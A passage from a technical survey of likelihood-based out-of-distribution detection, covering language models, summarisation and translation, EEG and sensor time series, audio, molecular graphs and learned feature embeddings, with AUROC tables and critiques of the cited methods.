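Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts and worse on both semantic shifts. Classifiers showed a similar weakness in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023), where some detectors did worse than guessing on a background shift. The paper's tentative explanation is that the longer Yelp reviews contain more clues to the writer's opinion, which makes the classifier more confident.

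Raw likelihood is therefore most useful for text when the background changes, and a background model might cancel this signal. Whether that is a loss depends on the application. In the experiment by Arora and colleagues, the classifier trained on film reviews judged 94.4% of the business reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews, so there was no need to flag the business reviews. But the accuracy of the classifier trained on SNLI fell from 90.1% to 77.9% on MNLI, so flagging the MNLI examples would have been useful.

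Perplexity is also subject to likelihood inversion. On altered MNLI examples in which the second sentence repeats most of the first but swaps a word for its opposite, AUROC was 0.045. On examples with the phrase "and true is true" added five times, it was 0.196. Repetition makes each word easy to predict from the words before it, much as a smooth surface makes each pixel easy to predict from its neighbours. The altered texts can be recognised in principle, since a simple word-count classifier trained on altered and unaltered examples separated them with an AUROC of at least 0.97.

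### Perplexity of summaries and translations

Some language models generate one text from another, and their perplexity measures how predictable the output is given the input, not how common the input is. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* that perplexity is an unreliable sign of unfamiliar input. For a model trained to summarise BBC articles, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For an English-to-French translation model, the AUROC was 0.363 on medical texts and 0.343 on texts about information technology.

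One possible reason is that a stock phrase can be very probable under the model and still be useless as a summary. For example, the summariser often produced the sentence "All images are copyrighted" when given a CNN article.

Ren and colleagues did better by comparing features instead of words. They fitted one Gaussian to the features of in-distribution texts and another to those of a broad collection, then scored each text by the difference between its distances to the two. The broad collection was C4, a large set of English web pages, for summarization and ParaCrawl, a set of translated web pages, for translation. The score computed from the generated summaries reached an AUROC of 0.958 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Replacing ParaCrawl with C4 made little difference for translation, so the choice of broad collection does not seem critical. The method failed on legal texts, with AUROCs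 of 0.389 for the English input and 0.355 for the French output. Of all the test sets, the legal texts shared the most individual words with the training data.

### A pretrained model as the reference

Anyone who fine-tunes a large language model on their own texts already has two models: the fine-tuned one and the pretrained base from which it started. Andi Zhang and colleagues, in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the difference between their log-likelihoods as a score:

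$$S(x) = \log p_{\mathrm{base}}(x) - \log p_{\mathrm{fine}}(x).$$

A high value marks a text as OOD. Fine-tuning on legal documents, for example, should raise the likelihood of a new contract much more than the likelihood of a recipe.

The base model is a natural reference because it has trained on a huge variety of text and so fits most OOD texts well, provided that they are ordinary language. A raw likelihood threshold implicitly assumes that OOD text follows a uniform distribution, under which nearly all texts would be meaningless strings of characters. The base model's distribution is a much more realistic assumption. The base model also shares its architecture, vocabulary and starting weights with the fine-tuned model, and Schirrmeister and colleagues found with images that such similarity helps two models cancel each other's biases. It needs no further training or choice of corruption,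 unlike a model of corrupted sentences.

Subtracting the base model's score also corrects for length. Each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so short texts tend to have higher likelihoods. Suppose a model trained on newsgroup posts has an average loss of 2.5 nats per token on a 300-token post and 4 nats per token on a 20-token film review. The log-likelihoods are −750 and −80, so the review gets a much higher likelihood even though its tokens are harder to predict. Both models score the same text, so the subtraction cancels most of this effect.

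The next table shows AUROC for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In the spam tests, the model trained only on legitimate messages.

| Training data vs OOD data | Likelihood | Ratio to base model |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts vs short film reviews (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts vs long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 (requests of 150 types vs unsupported ones) | 0.821 | 0.917 |
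| Enron email vs spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| SpamAssassin email vs spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Text messages vs spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The first row shows an inversion as severe as any on images, and the ratio removes it completely. In the same experiments, the method of Gangal and colleagues scored 0.981 on ROSTD, 0.955 on SNIPS and 0.883 on CLINC150, so a pretrained base was the better reference on all three. An earlier study found this ratio inferior to another method, but it used GPT-2, a far smaller model. The newsgroup results should be treated with some caution because Llama 2's pretraining data may have included public datasets such as IMDB. That would raise the base model's likelihood for the OOD texts and make them easier to detect.

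### Where the pretrained reference fails

The ratio did worse than the plain likelihood on spam text messages. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so the base model also assigns their messages low probability, and subtracting its score removes useful evidence. The SpamAssassin emails contain long technical headers, which also differ from normal prose. With a larger model of 13 billion parameters, the ratio's AUROC on text messages fell further, to 0.810. Fine-tuning the reference model on examples of spam raised it to at least 0.999, but this requires knowing what the OOD messages look like.

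The ratio has a different limit on CLINC150, where it scored 0.917, well below the 0.982 of a method that uses the labels of all 150 request types. The unsupported requests come from the same setting as the supported ones, so the words alone are less useful for distinguishing them.

Short questions were the hardest case. Andi Zhang and colleagues took Llama 2 models that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematics and law, and tested whether the ratio could detect questions from outside those fields. Because a short question gives little evidence of its field, they also had the fine-tuned model generate an answer and scored that answer. When given a question about whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model did an unnecessary calculation with percentages and output 30 as the answer. The table shows AUROC for three ways of applying the ratio. SQuAD 2.0, BoolQ and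 PIQA are collections of general questions.

| Fine-tuned model and OOD questions | Question only | Answer only | Answer, given the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics, BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.751 |
| Mathematics, PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.988 |
| Law, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.392 |
| Law, BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.131 |
| Law, PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

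Scoring the answer alone always beat guessing, but only modestly when the mathematics model was tested on questions from SQuAD 2.0 and BoolQ. Scoring the answer given the question worked best for mathematics but failed badly for law, where it ranked almost every PIQA question as more normal than the legal ones. The likelihood ratio, like the likelihood itself, can therefore rank out-of-distribution data as more normal than in-distribution data. A possible cause is that developers often train such models only to predict answers. The fine-tuned model's likelihood for a question then need not be higher in its own field, and the difference from the base model no longer measures familiarity.

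## Time series, brain recordings and graphs

Sensor readings are ordered, like letters and words, but they are continuous, so a detector again works with densities, whose ranking depends on how the data were recorded. Neighbouring readings usually resemble each other, as neighbouring pixels do. This is the property of images that tables most clearly lack, and some fixes developed for images could use it directly. For example, a diffusion model could fill in a hidden stretch of a recording, and a flow could group adjacent time steps as Glow groups adjacent pixels.

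Other assumptions about images have to be reworked for time series. Every reading in a heartbeat trace mixes the heartbeat with noise, so no part of the trace is background in the way that the black surround of an image is. A general reference collection is also hard to assemble, because recordings differ in sampling rate, units and number of channels. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) point out that brain signals and financial markets have little in common except that they vary over time, and that the field lacks large pretrained models.

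### Smoothed brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a continuous flow on TUAB, a collection of hospital recordings from more than 2,300 people. They repeated the experiments on CAUEEG, which has recordings from 1,122 people. Each input was a two-second segment of 19 channels, with 100 readings per second from each channel. This gives 3,800 values, close to the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

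They created OOD data by altering the test recordings in ways that could result from different equipment or a processing mistake. One alteration resampled the signal to a higher rate and cropped it to the original number of readings. At 200 readings per second, this stretches one second of brain activity over what the model treats as two, so the signal looks smoother. Others filtered out fast or slow waves, shuffled the channels, or measured the voltages against a different reference electrode.

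The table gives AUROC on TUAB. DoSE (density of states estimation) computes the log-likelihood and the two terms that the change-of-variables formula splits it into, then estimates how common each value is among held-out familiar data. SITN, the method of *The Signal in the Noise*, runs the flow backwards from an input to noise and tests whether that noise is consistent with a Gaussian.

| Alteration | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
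|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling to 125 Hz | 0.369 | 0.559 | 0.556 | 0.947 |
| Resampling to 150 Hz | 0.275 | 0.646 | 0.647 | 0.981 |
| Resampling to 200 Hz | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| Weakening waves above 30 Hz | 0.246 | 0.649 | 0.644 | 0.986 |
| Weakening waves above 15 Hz | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| Weakening waves below 8 Hz | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
| Swapping two channels | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
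| Shuffling all channels | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| New reference electrode (Cz) | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |

Likelihood increased with the strength of the resampling, just as it is higher for smooth images. The unaltered segments with the highest likelihoods had completely flat channels, the equivalent of a single-colour image, while segments with large electrical disturbances had the lowest. Likelihood became worse at detecting resampled signals as the amount of training data increased.

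The filters help to separate smoothness from entropy. Weakening slow waves makes a signal look rougher, yet the likelihood still rose. A short calculation suggests why. For a Gaussian signal whose statistics stay constant over time, dividing the power by $g$ across a share $f$ of the frequency range lowers the entropy per value by

$$\Delta h = \tfrac{f}{2}\ln g.$$

The recordings contain frequencies up to 50 Hz. With $g = 100$, weakening everything above 15 Hz lowers the entropy by about 1.6 nats per value, compared with 0.9 for everything above 30 Hz and 0.3 for the band from 1 to 8 Hz. The inversions in the table have the same order. Ranking the bands by variance alone would give a different order, because slow waves carry most of the power in an EEG. Real filters act gradually and brain signals are not exactly Gaussian, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

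Likelihood worked well when the alteration broke a relation between channels. Bomatter and Gouk had subtracted the average of the 19 channels from each reading, so the channels of every training segment sum to zero at each instant. Changing the reference electrode breaks this relation, which probably explains the 0.950. Shuffling the channels, which preserves the sum and changes only which channels resemble each other, was harder to detect. Typicality did worse than likelihood on both alterations, as it did on most tables.

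SITN had the highest score in every test on TUAB, although its authors include Bomatter and Gouk. On CAUEEG, DoSE scored slightly higher than SITN in six of the 15 tests. Neither method assumes anything specific to images. Four detectors based on a classifier's outputs mostly scored close to 0.5 on TUAB.

Detection also restored the accuracy of a medical classifier that judged whether a recording was normal. The classifier's accuracy was 80.5% on unaltered segments and 67.5% when half the segments were resampled to 200 Hz. SITN rejected roughly half of the mixed segments, using a threshold set on familiar data to give about 1% false alarms, and this brought the accuracy back to 80.7%. Rejecting segments on which the classifier had low confidence raised it only to 69.3%.

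All these results come from deliberately altered data. Natural differences are harder to evaluate because nobody knows to what extent a new hospital's patients should count as OOD. In a small test with nine people, the team trained the models on one person's recordings, and only SITN clearly separated that person from the other eight.

### Separating a repeated pattern from the remainder

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Time-Series Domain*, rebuilt the split between background and meaning for time series. Their method, seasonal ratio scoring, assumes that every example of a class $y$ is the sum of a fixed pattern and a remainder:

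$$x = S_y + r.$$

For running, $S_y$ might be the typical rhythm of a motion sensor, and $r$ the deviations of one particular run. The method works as follows:

1. Join all training examples of a class end to end and apply STL, a standard statistical procedure that separates a series into a repeating pattern, a slow trend and a remainder. The repeating pattern, with the average trend added, becomes $S_y$.
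2. Subtract $S_y$ from each training example of the class to obtain its remainder.
3. Train one conditional variational autoencoder (a VAE that also receives the class label) on the original series and another on the remainders.
4. For a new series, let a classifier predict the class $\hat{y}$, subtract $S_{\hat{y}}$, and compute

$$\mathrm{SR}(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \hat{y})}{p(r \mid \hat{y})}.$$

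5. Flag the series if its ratio lies too far above or below the average for the training data.

An optional step first stretches, compresses or shifts each series to line it up with the pattern. Without this step, subtracting a fixed heartbeat from a heartbeat that comes slightly later would leave two false peaks in the remainder.

Belkhouja and colleagues compare the pattern to the foreground of an image and the remainder to its background. They reject the image likelihood ratio for time series partly because it treats each value as entirely background or entirely foreground. Their split is additive, so each value can contain some of both, which suits sensor data better.

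The ratio itself is harder to justify. Ren and colleagues scored the same image under two different distributions. Here, the second model scores a shifted copy of the input under an equally shifted distribution. Subtracting a fixed pattern does not stretch the data, so with exact densities

$$p(x \mid y) = p(r \mid y) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

For example, if readings in a class follow $N(5, 1)$ and the pattern is 5, the remainders follow $N(0, 1)$. A familiar reading of 5 has a density of 0.399 both before and after the pattern is subtracted, and a strange reading of 9 has a density of 0.00013 both times. With perfect models, the ratio would therefore always be 1, even for OOD inputs, where Belkhouja and colleagues expect it to differ. Any signal must come from differences in how the two autoencoders err on unfamiliar series.

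The published method is also inconsistent, because its definition divides likelihoods but its pseudocode divides log-likelihoods. A quotient of log-likelihoods depends on the units of measurement, because changing the units adds the same constant to both logarithms. If the two values are −100 and −90, the quotient is 1.11, but adding 200 to each changes it to 0.91.

### Results on sensor data

The method nevertheless did well in many tests. Belkhouja and colleagues used 25 datasets from a public archive, including motion sensors, heart and brain recordings, and audio. They trained on one dataset and treated others as OOD. The table gives the mean AUROC for each of six training datasets, calculated from the paper's results with OOD data from the same field.

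| Training data | Likelihood | Likelihood regret | Seasonal ratio | Seasonal ratio, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulary word recognition (motion) | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Stand, walk, jump (heart) | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Cricket (human activity) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hand movement direction (brain) | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Heartbeat (audio) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
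| ERing (finger movements) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Raw likelihood did not invert on any of these six datasets, and on the hand-movement data it beat both likelihood regret and the unaligned ratio. Across the archive, the aligned ratio beat regret in 62% of the tests within a field and lost in 22%. Some losses were large. With recordings of worm movements (EigenWorms) as the training data, regret scored 1.00 against both character trajectories and handwritten digits, while the aligned ratio scored 1.00 against one of the three OOD datasets and 0.66 against the other two.

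The choice of OOD data makes some of these tests hard to interpret. When an OOD series was too short or had too few channels, Belkhouja and colleagues filled the gaps with zeros. Each series in the word-recognition data has 1,296 values (nine channels by 144 time steps), but each pen-drawn digit in one of their OOD datasets has only 16. Nearly 99% of each padded digit is zeros, so a one-line check for zeros would detect it. On this pair, raw likelihood scored only 0.54 and the seasonal ratio scored 0.95.

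Gungor and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark by drawing familiar and unfamiliar data from the same dataset. For each of 13 datasets from that archive, they trained networks on half of the classes and treated the other half as OOD, so both groups have the same sensors, channels and length. They compared eight existing detectors and some variants on three types of network.

Most of the leading methods did poorly. With the best of the seven ways of altering the training data, AUROC averaged only 0.634 across the detectors and selected datasets. Methods that model the features of a trained network did best. One of them compresses the features of each class to a few dimensions and flags inputs whose features it reconstructs poorly.

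The benchmark included no generative model of the raw series, so it provides no evidence about likelihood or the methods proposed to correct it. It also did not test seasonal ratio scoring, and it is still unknown whether that method can recognise a new class from the same sensors.

### Audio

Schirrmeister and colleagues expected audio to behave much like images. Frank and Ilse (2020) provide some evidence in *Problems using deep generative models for probabilistic audio source separation*. They wanted to separate a song into its instruments, which requires a model of each instrument that gives low likelihood to the others.

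The experiments used WaveNet, an autoregressive model adapted from PixelCNN, and FloWaveNet, a normalizing flow. Both were trained on one-second audio clips with 16,000 values each. One set of clips contained artificial sine, sawtooth, square and triangle waves. The other came from 150 songs with separate tracks for bass, drums, vocals and everything else.

Only the FloWaveNet models trained on artificial waves gave a clearly higher likelihood to the sound they were trained on than to the other sounds. On real music, neither kind of model could tell the instruments apart. The likelihoods were all high and in a similar range, rather than clearly higher for the instruments a model had not been trained on.

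Three of the four FloWaveNet models gave a high likelihood to complete silence, a constant signal, much as image models do to constant images. The exception was the model trained on square waves, probably because a square wave jumps between two values and is never zero.

Frank and Ilse also added noise to the training data to make the densities smoother. Even small amounts made the models much worse at telling the waves apart. With the most noise, the sine and sawtooth models gave random noise about the same likelihood as their own sounds. Kim and Yoon's image detector adds noise only when it scores an input, so it does not change the trained density.

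There is little evidence on audio. Frank and Ilse report average likelihoods but no AUROC, and they did not test a likelihood ratio against a general audio model. Bukhsh and Saeed (2022), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, describe the area as under-explored. Their detector compares a sound's learned features with those of its nearest neighbours in the training data and uses no generative model.

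### Likelihoods of molecular structures

A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. It has no grid, and its nodes have no fixed order, so a model should give a graph the same likelihood for any numbering of its nodes. Graphs also vary in size, which creates a problem that fixed-size images do not have.

Suppose a model assigns a density to the positions of $n$ atoms in space. Fixing the centre of the molecule leaves $3n - 3$ free coordinates. Switching from ångströms to nanometres makes every coordinate ten times smaller, so the log-density rises by

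$$(3n - 3)\ln 10.$$

This change of units adds about 200 nats for a structure with 30 atoms and 408 for one with 60, so it can reverse their order. That cannot happen in a table with a fixed number of columns.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues, 2025) tests likelihood on proteins, each bound to a small molecule called a ligand. Each graph has one node for each atom of the ligand and one for each nearby amino acid of the protein. The model represents a node's chemical type as a learned vector and attaches it to the node's position, so that a single diffusion process can add noise to both. This gives one continuous density for data that mix categories and measurements.

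Graber and colleagues trained the model on 10,510 protein–ligand complexes and held out seven protein families. The model assigned most of these families lower likelihoods than the training data, although the distributions overlapped considerably. The exception was the carbonic anhydrases, which received higher likelihoods. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of these proteins' ligands, which have fewer atoms. The density also depends on the number of coordinates, so the higher likelihoods could partly reflect size alone.

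They then added 18 measurements of the path each complex follows as the diffusion model turns it into noise. These include how far the path deviates from a direct route, how abruptly it accelerates and how strongly the model's corrections change between nearby points. Likelihood was still the most informative of the 19 measurements. The final score compares how common a complex's combination of measurements is among familiar complexes with how common it is among unfamiliar ones.

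The table compares this score with detectors that use the features of GEMS, a network trained to predict how strongly a ligand binds.

| Held-out group | Diffusion path and likelihood | GEMS features |
|---|---|---|
| HIV proteases | 0.963 | 0.922 |
| Carbonic anhydrases | 0.951 | 0.728 |
| Kinases | 0.842 | 0.804 |
| Estrogen receptors | 0.754 | 0.721 |
| Transporter proteins | 0.639 | 0.919 |

The new score fixes the inversion on carbonic anhydrases. But Graber and colleagues call the method unsupervised even though they fitted the final classifier to examples of both familiar and OOD complexes. A user who expects an unknown protein family has no such OOD examples to fit. The GEMS detectors were trained only on familiar complexes, although the team reported the best of five for each group.

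Across eight datasets, GEMS's average prediction error was larger where the median likelihood was lower, with a correlation of −0.88. The calculation excluded the carbonic anhydrases, the one group for which the likelihood was known to be misleading.

### Reconstructions and prototypes of molecules

Other generative detectors for graphs do not use the likelihood as their score. GraphDE models how a graph is generated and infers a hidden variable that indicates whether the graph belongs to the training environment. According to *Causality and Independence Enhancement for Biased Node Classification* (2023), GraphDE can also find outliers in the training data and give them less weight.

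Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing OOD Detection in Molecular Graphs*, adapted reconstruction-based detection from images to molecules. Their first detector adds noise to a molecule, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and compares the features of the original and the reconstruction. Familiar and unfamiliar molecules often received similar scores, partly because they share parts such as benzene rings. The method was also slow because each new molecule needs many denoising steps.

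The second detector, PGR-MOOD, prepares a set of prototype molecules in advance. It makes them by denoising noisy training molecules, guiding the process towards a batch of familiar molecules and away from artificial outliers. A copy of the diffusion model with randomly altered weights generates these outliers. A new molecule's score is its similarity to the closest prototype.

Comparing two molecules requires a distance that works without a fixed order or size. If $A$ records the bonds of a molecule and $X$ the features of its atoms, the distance is

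$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\Big(\alpha\,\big(A_1(i,j) - A_2(k,l)\big)^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|X_1(i) - X_2(k)\|^2\Big)\,\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}.$$

Here $\pi_{ik}$ is the extent to which atom $i$ of the first molecule matches atom $k$ of the second. The formula uses the matching that best aligns both atoms and bonds, and $\alpha$, set to 0.5, balances the two.

The next table shows AUROC on some of the ten tests. The OOD molecules differ in their core structure (scaffold), their size, or the laboratory test (assay) that measured them. The GOOD-D detector learns features by comparing graphs and uses no generative model.

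| Test | GraphDE | GOOD-D | Reconstruction | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugOOD IC50, scaffold | 0.692 | 0.854 | 0.788 | 0.916 |
| DrugOOD IC50, size | 0.787 | 0.916 | 0.685 | 0.938 |
| DrugOOD EC50, assay | 0.662 | 0.652 | 0.602 | 0.867 |
| GOOD-HIV, scaffold | 0.657 | 0.624 | 0.612 | 0.856 |
| GOOD-HIV, size | 0.667 | 0.722 | 0.697 | 0.884 |

The prototypes scored highest on all ten tests, and plain reconstruction scored below GOOD-D on every one. The special distance explains little of this improvement over plain reconstruction. When Shen and colleagues replaced it with the simpler comparison of features, AUROC fell by only 0.005 to 0.021. AUROC fell by 0.033 to 0.059 when they removed the guidance towards familiar molecules.

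### Artificial outliers for nodes

Sometimes the unfamiliar input is a single node in a large graph, such as a user in a social network. *GOLD* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative model, either a VAE or a diffusion model, to train a detector for such nodes. The generative model produces embeddings (the feature vectors that a graph network computes for the nodes) rather than graphs.

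Training alternates between two steps. The generative model first learns to imitate the embeddings of familiar nodes. The graph network and a small detector then learn to tell the real embeddings from the imitations, which pushes the two groups apart. Repeating the cycle keeps the imitations close enough to the familiar data to be useful as outliers. The score starts from the energy of a node, computed from the classifier's raw outputs $z_c$ for each category:

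$$e = -\log\sum_c \exp(z_c).$$

The method averages each node's energy with that of its neighbours and passes the result through the detector. A high final energy marks a node as OOD. This averaging assumes that two linked nodes tend to be either both familiar or both unfamiliar, much as some image methods assume that adjacent pixels belong together. The generative model is used only during training.

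With the diffusion model, GOLD reached an AUROC of 0.995 on Twitch, a set of social networks from different regions, compared with 0.900 for the best earlier method that used no real outliers. GOLD scored 0.846 when it generated the artificial outliers only once, without the alternating training. On a network of research papers in which the OOD papers come from later years, GOLD scored 0.739, compared with 0.724 for the best earlier method without real outliers and 0.755 for a method trained on real outliers.

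## Scoring learned features instead of raw inputs

GOLD's generative model works on embeddings instead of graphs. A likelihood detector can do the same with any data for which a pretrained encoder exists, meaning a network $E$ that turns an input $x$ into a vector of features. One keeps the encoder fixed, computes the embeddings of the training data, fits a density $p$ to them, and flags a new input if

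$$\log p(E(x))$$

is low. This is still Bishop's rule, applied to different data.

An encoder is designed to discard most of the information in its input, unlike the re-encodings in Le Lan and Dinh's argument, which lose none. Two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel and still have similar embeddings, so the density no longer has to account for light, texture and position. But if the encoder gives an unfamiliar input the same embedding as a familiar one, no density model of the embeddings can separate them. The density also still depends on the encoding, which the user now sets by choosing an encoder.

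### Flows on image and text features

Kirichenko and colleagues tried this in 2020, using EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, to extract 1,792 features from each image. They trained a RealNVP flow on the features of one dataset and tested it on those of two others. The table compares its AUROC with that of a RealNVP trained on pixels.

| Training data vs OOD data | Pixels | Features |
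|---|---|---|
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

The inversions disappeared, although CIFAR-10 vs SVHN remained far from solved. Lower dimension cannot fully explain the improvement, because the 1,792 features are still more than half as many as the 3,072 pixel values. The encoder may not fully explain it either, because the flow for features used fully connected networks, and a fully connected Glow had already done much better than a convolutional one on the pixels of Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST.

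In addition to tabular data, Kim and colleagues tested on ten sets of ready-made embeddings from ADBench, five from image collections and five from text collections. Each task divides a single collection into normal and anomalous examples, so the SVHN task does not test whether a detector can tell house numbers from photographs. They again used NICE, the constant-volume flow that did well on raw tables, as the density model and compared it with six other neural detectors.

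| Embedding set | NICE likelihood | Best neural rival |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.953 | 0.941 |
| MVTecAD (industrial products) | 0.910 | 0.887 |
| SVHN | 0.584 | 0.577 |
| agnews (news) | 0.759 | 0.725 |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 0.655 | 0.609 |
| imdb (film reviews) | 0.501 | 0.540 |

The flow ranked first on nine of the ten sets, all but imdb. The ranking means little on SVHN, where all seven detectors scored below 0.59, or on imdb, where none reached 0.54. The simplest explanation is that these embeddings contain little information that distinguishes normal from anomalous examples, and no density model can restore what is missing.

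Kim and colleagues attribute the absence of severe inversions to weaker correlation between features. They estimate an intrinsic dimension of 23 for the CIFAR-10 embeddings and 18 for the SVHN embeddings, which have 512 features each. The ratios of intrinsic dimension to number of features are therefore 4.5% and 3.5%, compared with 0.4% and 0.2% for the raw pixels. The embeddings are still much more strongly correlated than the study's four example tables, whose ratios range from 39% to 81%, although a few of its other tables fall below 10%. The ratios for CIFAR-10 and SVHN are also too close to explain why detection worked on one set and hardly at all on the other.

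### Diffusion models on features

Järve and colleagues tested whether a more powerful density model would make feature likelihoods competitive with the best existing detectors. They took features from the layer before the output in the ResNet-18 classifiers of OpenOOD, a public benchmark. They then trained a variational diffusion model, which learns its own noise schedule, on these features and computed log-likelihoods with a numerical solver. They compared this approach with six leading methods from the benchmark that use the same classifiers.

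The benchmark divides OOD data into "near" datasets, which resemble the training data, and "far" ones, which do not. The next table shows average AUROCs for the diffusion likelihood and three alternatives. The Gaussian has a separate variance for each feature but no correlations between features. The nearest-neighbour method, one of the six rival methods, scores an input by its distance to similar training examples. Järve and colleagues devised the class-based diffusion loss, which adds heavy noise to the features and compares how well the model predicts that noise given each of the classifier's five most likely categories.

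| Score | CIFAR-10, near | far | CIFAR-100, near | far | ImageNet-200, near | far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.932 |
| Class-based diffusion loss | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.809 | 0.857 |

On CIFAR-10, the likelihood comes close to the nearest-neighbour method. It reached 0.933 against SVHN and 0.865 against CIFAR-100, where the pixel likelihoods of diffusion models had scored barely above 0.5. Part of that gain comes from category labels, because the features come from a classifier trained to separate the ten CIFAR-10 categories. The diffusion model also received category labels during training, although the likelihoods in the table were calculated without them.

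The failure on ImageNet-200, a selection of 200 ImageNet categories, is harder to dismiss. A Gaussian that takes less than a minute to fit did clearly better than a diffusion model that trained for almost 19 hours. Järve and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model was too small or badly tuned for 200 categories. On CIFAR-100, held-out familiar images received lower likelihoods than training images, which suggests the opposite problem, overfitting. Scoring features therefore still requires a density model that fits well, and a user with no OOD data might not notice a bad fit.

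In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) obtained much better results on the full ImageNet collection of 1,000 categories. They trained a diffusion model on the features of one encoder at a time and calculated the likelihood with a solver. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card. The OOD data were OpenImage-O (varied photographs), Textures, iNaturalist (plants and animals) and ImageNet-O, the closest to the training data.

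With ViT-B/16, an encoder trained to classify ImageNet images, the average AUROC was 0.952 without further use of labels. Giving the diffusion model the classifier's predicted category raised it to 0.964, slightly above the 0.962 achieved by the best of the nine established label-based methods. ViT was an unusually favourable choice, as the next table shows. The residual method measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features.

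| Encoder | Training | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | with labels | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.929 |
| DeiT | with labels | 0.829 | 0.855 | 0.842 |
| ResNet-50d | with labels | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.870 |
| DINOv2 | without labels | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| DINO | without labels | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| MAE | without labels | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |

Changing the encoder shifts the likelihood's score by up to 0.31, while changing the detector shifts it by at most 0.07 for any encoder in the table. On all five labelled encoders other than ViT, including three not shown, the likelihood was the weakest of the label-free methods. Ding and colleagues suggest that convolutional encoders such as ResNet-50d do worse because they produce more features, which makes the density harder to learn. That cannot explain why DeiT does worse than ViT, since both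 have the same architecture and 768 features.

Likelihood inversion can also occur in feature space. On iNaturalist, the likelihood of MAE features had an AUROC of 0.414, and the other two methods also fell below 0.5, although they use no likelihood. MAE learns by filling in hidden patches of images, so its features probably retain much of the pixel detail that other encoders discard.

Ding and colleagues also trained diffusion models with randomly chosen settings on DINOv2 features. They found that models that fit held-out ImageNet features better also detected OOD images better. This is encouraging because a user can measure the fit without OOD data, although in theory a better density model is not guaranteed to be a better detector.

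### Noise in place of the image

The detector by Kim and Yoon that adds stronger noise to less familiar images also relies on an encoder. Its full name is Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation, or SPEM. It stores the features of all training images in a memory bank, and the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between a new image's features and those in the bank sets the strength of the noise:

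$$x' = x + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim N\big(0,\, (1-\lambda)^2\alpha^2 I\big).$$

The encoder was a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, and $\alpha$ was 0.4. The noise is meant to offset the entropy difference that causes inversion. The final score is still the flow's likelihood.

On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, SPEM worked as well when the flow received only the noise. The next table shows the same pattern on other dataset pairs, with $\alpha$ reduced to 0.1 for the noise-only version. The last column uses the similarity $\lambda$ directly as a score, without a flow.

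| Pair | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

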